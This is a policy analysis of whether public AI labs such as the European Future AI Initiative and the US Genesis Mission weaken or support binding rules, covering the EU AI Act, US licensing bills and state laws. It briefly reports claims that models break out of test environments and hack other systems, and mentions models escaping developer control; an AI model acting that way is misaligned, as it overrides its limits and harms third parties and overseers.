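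Each side took what helped it reach its own goal. A safety method that also makes a model more reliable, and therefore easier to sell, would probably spread in the same way. A method that makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable would need outside pressure, such as customers who insist on it or courts that hold developers liable for leaving it out. Either kind of method would also have to work on models more capable than any the public lab had built, which the lab could not check without access to private models. Someone outside the company would need a way to confirm that it was using the method, because a developer could announce that it had adopted one and then apply it only lightly.

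Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories that would have preferred to wait released their data quickly because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust controlled most of the money and could shut them out of the project. Celera did not depend on those grants, and it never made the quarterly data releases it had offered. A government could similarly make safety methods a condition of public contracts or subsidised computing, but a frontier developer that needed neither would be as free to refuse as Celera was.

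## The European Future AI Initiative and the EU AI Act

A frontier developer that sells in the European Union must comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, whereas Celera could opt out of the genome project's data rules. A public AI lab in Europe therefore starts work with binding rules for private developers already in force.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a public AI lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Their partner is the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The Commission therefore both supports the lab and regulates the companies ahead of it.

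### What the seven governments launched

According to the Élysée, EFAI will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the lab will be non-profit and that its private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

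Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments will contribute time on their supercomputers, but that each country's exact commitment is still open. If the €1 billion includes the value of that time, the public contribution comes to only about €200 million over five years. The computing under discussion is 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would cost €200 million every year at an assumed commercial rent of €2 an hour. Either the governments are valuing this time at much less than the market price, or the €1 billion leaves out most of the computing.

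EFAI counts as a public lab because governments are founding it and supplying its machines, even though most of the announced cash is private. Its backers could strongly influence what it studies. They might also expect it to help European industry, which could make it hard to persuade them to support safety research.

The lab's reported aims are mostly scientific. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), it is meant to study new AI architectures (the basic designs of models), including models of the physical world. Such models learn to predict how objects move and respond, which would be useful for robots. Le Fil IA does not mention safety as an aim. The lab has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

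### Two years of CERN comparisons

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN, the physics laboratory. That idea led to a pilot scheme called RAISE. In February 2025 she used the comparison differently, describing a partnership to build AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, as "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). Hoos and Irgens complained about this kind of use, since a computing centre that companies can rent is not a research laboratory.

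EFAI is closer to the original meaning, and it seems to have grown out of a more recent plan. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission were due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG, the think tank that had earlier asked for €30–35 billion for a CERN for AI, called the plan the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and urged its founders to settle the mission, security and leadership early. The new lab has the same three sponsors and the same initials, but it arrived at least eight months late and with five more countries.

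Several other European projects have similar names. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a Commission competition to build a large European model on public supercomputers. A project called EUROPA won it. Next Frontier AI is a competition in which Germany's federal innovation agency, SPRIND, funds teams trying to start new AI labs. Neither is a laboratory run jointly by governments.

At the same Paris summit, eight large companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) names Mistral AI, Airbus and BMW among them and reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. The pledge is a separate agreement about industrial projects, so its figures should not be added to the lab's.

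### How much computing the lab would have

EFAI has no models to compare with other labs', so its computing power is the best available guide to whether it will trail. The only published figure, from the site Le Fil IA, is 100 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The figure needs some caution because software wrote the article from a FrenchWeb story and no human read it before the site published it.

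It is plausible, though. Jupiter, Europe's largest supercomputer, has about 24,000 AI chips and sits in Germany, one of the founding countries. Running nonstop, it could supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year. The lab would need the equivalent of just under half of that, which seven governments could put together from several machines.

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 100 million GPU-hours equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. An H100, the Nvidia chip generation that Jupiter uses, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Real training runs often achieve around 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The lab's yearly total would then be

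100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP,

where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The choice of chip matters a good deal. With A100s, the older generation in Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, the same number of hours would yield about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips it would be about 3.6 × 10^26.

EFAI looks competitive if judged by a single training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations in training. EFAI could match that if it used most of a year's computing allowance on one model.

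But a research programme needs far more computing than its final training run uses. Researchers test designs at small scale, discard most of them, and repeat runs that fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that final training runs used a minority of OpenAI's research computing. If EFAI used a tenth of its yearly allowance on its largest model, that model would get about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab looking for new architectures might well use even less on its largest run, because it learns more from many medium-sized experiments than from one very large model.

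Comparing whole programmes is therefore more informative. CFG had called for 200,000 GB200 superchips, each of which joins two Blackwell chips to an ordinary processor and does roughly the work of five H100s. A gigafactory was to have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, according to era.gv.at's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). Among private companies, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so OpenAI's capacity can be roughly converted into a number of H100s.

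| Computing capacity | Rough equivalent in H100 chips | FLOP a year at the same efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EFAI, if the reported GPU-hours are right | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| One gigafactory, as planned in 2025 | at least 100,000 | at least 1.3 × 10^27 |
| CFG's proposal for a CERN for AI | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| OpenAI in 2025 | 1.4 million | 1.7 × 10^28 |

EFAI would have about a ninetieth of the computing power CFG thought a competitive lab needed, and less than a hundredth of what OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers, so the gap in research computing is smaller than the gap in the table. Even if only a quarter of OpenAI's computing went to research, that would be about 30 times EFAI's supply. OpenAI and its rivals are also still growing. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million AI chips, with more than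 a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026.

Comparing funding leads to a similar conclusion. CFG's €30–35 billion over three years is at least €10 billion a year. EFAI has announced an initial €1 billion, which is about €200 million a year if it covers the same five years as the private commitments.

Europe could give the lab more machines later, but public computing is scarce everywhere outside the United States and China. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that even Europe and Canada together do not match the giant American data centres. The planned gigafactories would help, but they would cost €4–5 billion or more each and are meant to be largely commercial, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The lab would presumably have to compete with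 paying customers for time on them.

EFAI will therefore almost certainly trail in general-purpose models, at least for its first few years. Its best chance of doing better is to find an architecture that needs far less computing. But the lab is supposed to be open, and a company with a hundred times as many chips could take a published design and build the large version first. EFAI would then have made frontier models more capable without gaining any control over them.

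### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages. The duties for frontier developers are in a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

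The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble mentions help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model that does not act as people intended. Critics of a trailing lab usually have these dangers in mind.

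The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with less compute has systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

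Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft or tampering. A code of practice from July 2025 explains in detail how to do this. Companies that sign it agree, for example, to set risk levels in advance and to send the Commission a report on a model's risks before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must still show that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

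For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under this chapter. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict a model's sale or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

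The rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there who can answer to the authorities. This matters because the leading companies are American and their strongest followers are Chinese. A company can avoid the Act only by staying out of the EU market, which has about 450 million people.

### What the Act leaves free

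The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it doesn't cap the computation they may use. The Commission can intervene after a release, but that may be too late if anyone can download and copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

The Act's obligations for models also depend on the European market, so a company could avoid them by training a very dangerous model in Texas, using it for its own research, and never offering it to a European customer. The preamble exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. This gap matters because a model could help design its successors, or escape its developer's control, before anyone sells access to it.

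Much also depends on how firmly the Commission uses its powers. The duty to reduce systemic risk does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and the code of practice leaves companies to propose their own acceptable levels. Under the same wording, a weak regulator could accept almost any well-written framework, and a strong one could force a developer to delay a release.

Even with these gaps, Europe has minimum rules for AI, as the United States had for fuel economy during the clean-car partnership. The lab could still weaken enforcement of those rules or reduce support for stronger ones.

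### The lab as a regulated developer

EFAI may itself come under the Act. With the reported allowance, all its chips together would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 25 days. Even the cautious estimate for its largest model, a tenth of a year's computing, exceeds it.

Whether the duties would apply depends on what the lab does with the model. The Act exempts models used only for scientific research, and it generally does not cover research on a model before the developer puts it on the market. A model that EFAI studied internally would be exempt. If EFAI released a model for companies to use, the model would probably lose the exemption, although a non-profit lab might dispute that giving away a model is a commercial activity. The Act relaxes some other requirements for open models, but those with systemic risk must still meet the safety duties.

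The Commission would then have to regulate a lab it helped found. It might treat the lab leniently, or interpret an unclear duty loosely for everybody so that the lab could meet it. It can also raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold as technology changes. There may be good reasons to do so, since a model trained with that much compute is no longer exceptional, but the Commission's role in founding the lab would also give it a stake in the decision.

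American companies could exploit the same conflict. A company fined by the Commission could complain that Europe was punishing a competitor of its own lab. Even an unfair complaint could make officials hesitate, especially during a trade dispute.

The lab's experience could also help the Commission judge a company's claim that a duty is impossible to meet, but only if the lab does safety work and regulators can talk to its staff. EFAI's reported aims give little reason to expect much safety work.

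### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the lab was taking shape, the EU amended the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The amendment's main effect is to postpone the duties for "high-risk" AI systems. In the Act, this term covers systems for particular sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit or controlling medical equipment, rather than the most capable models. Duties for the group that includes hiring and credit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect, but will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, are delayed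 by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The amendment also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that use AI to create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, the day the seven governments launched EFAI.

The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models, the 10^25 presumption and the August 2026 date for enforcement. It weakened the AI Act substantially, but mostly in a part that does little about catastrophic risk. The delay is a real loss for someone whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027, but the law's protection against a frontier model helping to make a biological weapon is about as strong as before.

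The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to know whether they comply were not ready. Industry had also lobbied hard for a delay. Postponement is one of the three forms of displacement, so the question here is whether a public lab contributed to it.

### An answer to dependence

EFAI's founders have presented it as a way to rely less on foreign companies. The Élysée's announcement refers to "sovereign" AI research. Telecompaper and Benchmark.pl describe the aim as reducing reliance on technology from the United States and China. The wider European plans use the same language. Open Future quotes von der Leyen in September 2025 calling a European AI "essential for our future independence". At the Paris summit, Macron spoke of a race that Europe could win, in remarks on the eight-company pledge reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back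 projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

The first of the four tests is whether founders or supporters presented the body as the answer to the risk. On this record, EFAI's did not, so it offers poor cover for now. A minister seems more likely to use it to deflect a different question, such as why European hospitals depend on two or three American suppliers.

EFAI could change how it presents itself. The CERN label, once used for a research council, is already used for computing centres, and a lab that needs more money in 2030 may attract more support by emphasising safety if sovereignty has lost its appeal. EFAI would give unregulated private development better cover if it opened a small safety group and its founders began to describe the whole lab as Europe's response to dangerous AI.

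### Did the lab displace a rule?

The first reason for suspicion is the founders' history. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for what negotiators then called foundation models. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. They were worried about young European companies, particularly France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. All three governments are now founders of EFAI. The evidence against the UN Forum on Forests was similar, since the country that proposed it had long opposed a treaty.

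The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the three governments failed to block the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which became law in 2024, more than two years before the governments launched the lab. They also had no need for a decoy, because they had openly opposed the rules out of fear for European companies and now openly support a lab for much the same reason.

Industry made a second attempt in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act's rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August. In November it proposed the delay for high-risk systems.

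France and Germany, the two governments behind the European Frontier AI Initiative, also pressed for that delay, calling in November 2025 for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk duties. This is the closest link between the lab and a weakened rule, both in timing and in who was involved, but it does not show that one caused the other. Companies and governments had been complaining about the cost of the Act for months, and the official reason for postponement was that standards were missing. The lab was also planned to work on new architectures, so it would have been a poor substitute for rules on hiring software.

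On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to a CERN for AI, the Commission adopted a work programme that announced the withdrawal of a draft directive on AI liability. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. It was a specific draft with a public sponsor, so it meets part of the standard for displacement. But the Commission's reason for withdrawing it was unrelated to computing centres or a lab. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the draft, and several governments had doubted that the directive was necessary.

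A common cause explains these events better than displacement does. After Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness in September 2024, the Commission made growth its priority. Someone who believes Europe is falling behind will want both to spend more on AI and to reduce the burden on companies that build it. The lab and the lighter rules would then appear together even if neither affected the other.

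The two explanations lead to different predictions. If competitiveness is the common cause, the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties even without a plan for a lab. If the lab provided cover, we would expect negotiators to have cited it as a reason to relax the rules, and supporters of strict rules to have softened their demands after hearing about it. The public arguments for the Omnibus were about costs, standards and legal uncertainty, which favours the common-cause explanation. But some government could still have privately agreed to the delay in return for the lab, or the reverse.

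### The result so far

EFAI passes the third test more clearly than any of the historical cases except perhaps clean-car research. Frontier developers are already subject to a binding rule, enforced by fines and the power to remove a model from the market, though it doesn't cover models they keep in-house outside Europe. The first two tests show little sign of cover, since the founders promised independence and no rule is known to have been weakened or dropped because of the lab.

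The last test can't be applied yet. Europe had its main rules before its lab, so the useful question is whether those rules get stronger or weaker while the lab is running. August 2027 will be an early chance to check, because models released before August 2025 must comply by then and EFAI should have started work. A fairer time to judge would be when the private commitments end, after about five years.

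By then the Commission will have a record of cases. A fine or a forced change to a leading company's model would be good evidence that the lab had not made the Commission more lenient. Having neither might only mean that the companies had complied, and one would have to read the Commission's evaluations to check. It would be more worrying if the Commission found a serious breach, did not act on it, and cited the interests of European AI as the reason.

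## United States proposals to license frontier AI

The AI Act lets a company release a powerful model in Europe and answer to the Commission afterwards. Licensing would instead require the developer to get permission before it trained, used or released the model. No federal law in the United States requires such permission, although most frontier developers are American. In the Congress that ended in January 2025, a group of senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department but never became law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three new proposals, one of which would create a full licensing system.

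### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to define which models it covers, usually by the computation used to train them. A House bill from July sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later modifications as well as the original training run, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That threshold may already be too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in training, as Jared Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

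The developer then applies for a license. The application would probably describe how the company trained the model, how the model did on tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, how the company protects the weights from theft, and what it will do if something goes wrong. An evaluator, who can be a government employee or a government-approved private firm, checks the application and runs its own tests.

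Next, an official decides. If the official doesn't answer, the developer has to wait under a true licence, but can go ahead if the government only has a power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed framework that required an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

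As a hypothetical example, if six developers each submitted five models a year and each review took ten evaluators 30 days, one team of ten could finish about 12 of the 30 reviews. A licensing requirement would delay the other 18 models, while the framework would let them be released unreviewed. Reviewing all 30 within the year would take 25 evaluators. If each developer also had to submit a new internal version every month, that would add 72 reviews and require another 60 evaluators.

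The regulator can attach conditions to its permission, such as requiring the developer to check customers' identities before selling them a model, or to watch for misuse and report incidents. The regulator also needs a way to withdraw permission if the developer breaks a condition or a new danger appears. Withdrawal works best when customers use the model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off.

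Some bills would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get permission first. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

### What a release licence misses

If a developer needs permission only for public release, it can still train any model and use it inside the company, much as it can under the AI Act. A release licence would not stop a thief from stealing the weights before the regulator had seen the model, or stop the model itself from causing harm while the developer tests it or uses it internally. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies'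 models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Congress could close much of this gap by requiring permission for internal use as well. It could also require permission before training starts, but the regulator would have no model to test yet, so it would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its smaller models. Permission in stages might work better, with tests at set points during training and a right to stop the run if the results are bad.

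The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is milder. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. The government would learn more about work inside the companies, but that information alone wouldn't let it stop any of the work.

### The three proposals of December 2026

The three proposals are the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that the bills share a basic structure. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

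| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What release requires | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block dangerous models |
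| Status in early December 2026 | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December | Revised version of a July bill |

The MONITOR Act is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, though they add that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still make a big difference, because an informal arrangement can end whenever the president loses interest. Schiff (2026) had argued for legislation in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that only a law could require them everywhere.

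The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what companies do internally. Evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a developer could not avoid the tests by keeping a model to itself. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

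The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model used for bookkeeping broke into another firm's server, that firm could hold the developer responsible. This would give companies a reason to prevent harms that the evaluators had not thought to test for. Liability would do less to prevent a catastrophe, since the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

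The FRONTIER Act, at least in its July form, would have the government license private verification organisations rather than AI developers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. These organisations would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework, its written plan for managing risk, was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would certify that the developer was following its framework. The Commerce Department would step in only if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached.

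The July bill also gave its regulator little independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. A secretary who wanted to regulate the industry lightly could choose someone who agreed.

None of the three proposals is law. The House sponsors released the SAFE AI text for comment, according to Targeted News Service, which carried Schiff's announcement a day later. The original FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan. Any bill that Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house.

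Even if the SAFE AI draft became law quickly, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it was signed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, developers would not face most of the new duties until September 2028.

### State laws that require reports

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer publishes its safety framework and reports serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't need the state's approval to release a model.

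| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law also covers some work inside companies, since large developers must regularly give the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

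The state laws carry small penalties. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, they cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, while a federal draft from June allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The state laws also define catastrophic risk fairly narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, so the same total damage spread across thousands of small frauds might not count.

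In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing partly that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that included neither the ban nor the board.

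SB 1047 also planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 kept that plan and paired it with binding duties, but dropped SB 1047's strictest rule. This looks like the pattern that critics of a public AI lab expect, although Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were not about the cluster. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

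### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government has been active in AI without requiring licences. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, the closest thing in Washington to a public AI lab. Under the order, the Energy Department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training scientific AI models. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and names fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to take part, but the order gives the department no power over the models they build for themselves.

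Officials have promoted the Genesis Mission as a way to speed up science and stay ahead of other countries. None seems to have offered it as a reason to leave frontier developers unregulated, and it would be a strange one, since making AI safer isn't among the programme's stated aims.

The Super Intelligence Force could more plausibly give cover to unregulated private development. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026) reports that Trump announced this task force on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The White House can put a lot of pressure on companies that want government contracts. But no act of Congress requires these audits, so a company could refuse without breaking a federal audit law,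 and a later president could drop the demand.

An earlier federal measure was explicitly voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that CAISI, the reviewing office, had no funding for the reviews unless Congress approved it. A prominent but voluntary and unfunded measure could have reduced the pressure on Congress to act. Instead, a Republican and a Democrat in the House used it to argue for a law. They called the order an important step and presented their own draft bill in Bloomberg Government that same week.

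Proposals in Congress have since become stronger. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, and two of them would set binding standards or require approval. There is little sign so far that the Super Intelligence Force has weakened demand for legislation. A vote would be a better test. If members of Congress who had supported mandatory audits voted against them because the Force already had auditors in place, that would be strong evidence that the Force was displacing legislation.

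The administration gives other reasons for opposing strict rules, mainly competition. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). An order from December 2025 states that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that fifty sets of state rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

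The White House held these views before it had a task force to point to. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. A government that already opposes strong rules doesn't need a public institution as a reason to reject them. Such cover would matter more to undecided members of Congress.

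### What a public lab would add

A licensing office would need staff who can test frontier models, and a public lab could train those staff. The federal government already has some of this capacity. The Office of Sen. Luján (2023) argued for government testbeds by saying that the Energy Department, through its national laboratories, had the strongest AI expertise of any federal agency.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 would have used that expertise to prepare for licensing. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would have had 90 days to start a mandatory testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not comply. The department would then have used the results to recommend standards and licensing requirements to Congress (bill text,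 congress.wiki). Public research could then have directly informed legislation, though Congress could still have ignored the recommendations. The department now runs the Genesis Mission, so it would also have been responsible for testing its own partners' models.

The lab could also develop test methods. A licence is hard to defend in court if the regulator can't show that its tests measure what they are supposed to. The lab's researchers could develop methods on older models, then check them on newer ones if the law gave them access. They could also give the licensing office a second opinion when its evaluators and a company disagreed. Private verifiers are less suited to this if their income depends on the developers they check.

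Embedded evaluators like those in the SAFE AI draft could help a trailing public lab keep up with the newest methods. If the lab's staff spent a year inside a frontier developer as government evaluators, they would return with recent knowledge, subject to rules on trade secrets.

The lab would not give the government legal power over companies. If its researchers found that a new model could help someone design a virus, they could warn the developer and the public, but only an official acting under a law could order the developer to hold the model back, demand its records or fine it for refusing. A country that built the lab but postponed the licensing law would have no legal way to act on the lab's evidence of danger.

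### Which companies a government can reach

A lab's member states can license only the companies they have some power over. The United States has the most power, because many frontier developers have their headquarters, staff and data centres there. It could require permission for training and internal use as well as release. It could also regulate foreign companies that sell in its market, much as the EU does. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, applied to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", wherever its offices were.

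The seven governments behind EFAI are in a weaker position. They can regulate what American companies sell in Europe, but they cannot license training runs in the United States. Their evaluators, however skilled, would have no right to enter an American developer's offices. Binding rules on the training of most frontier models would have to come from the United States, which isn't a member of the lab.

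American licensing would have a similar gap for foreign models and developers. The United States could forbid domestic companies from hosting an unlicensed Chinese model, but it could not easily stop people from downloading one whose weights were public. It also couldn't make a Chinese developer that did no business in America apply for permission to train. A joint lab would close this gap only if the countries with the leading developers joined and its founding agreement required each member to license the developers in its own territory.

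### Capture, delay and incumbents

AI companies already have a lot of influence over the rules. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and likely to forestall stronger regulation. Opponents called an earlier version of FRONTIER "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If companies captured the licensing office, its approval could become legitimacy cover, because a model with a government licence looks safe whether or not anyone tested it properly.

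Supporters of licensing can reply that capture is a reason to divide power among several bodies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) made this argument for the June draft, which let state attorneys general share enforcement so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". Publishing test results would also help, since outsiders could see when the licensing office had licensed a model that did badly. A public lab could repeat some of the tests if it didn't depend on the companies for money or computing.

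Companies update their models often, and a review that takes months could delay security fixes along with risky new abilities. Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the developers. That may be true, but they would still need enough qualified people. A licensing law could require only notice for minor updates and reserve full reviews for models that are much more capable than the last one approved. Some delay would remain, and that is part of the purpose of licensing, since testing is of little use if the developer releases the model before the results arrive.

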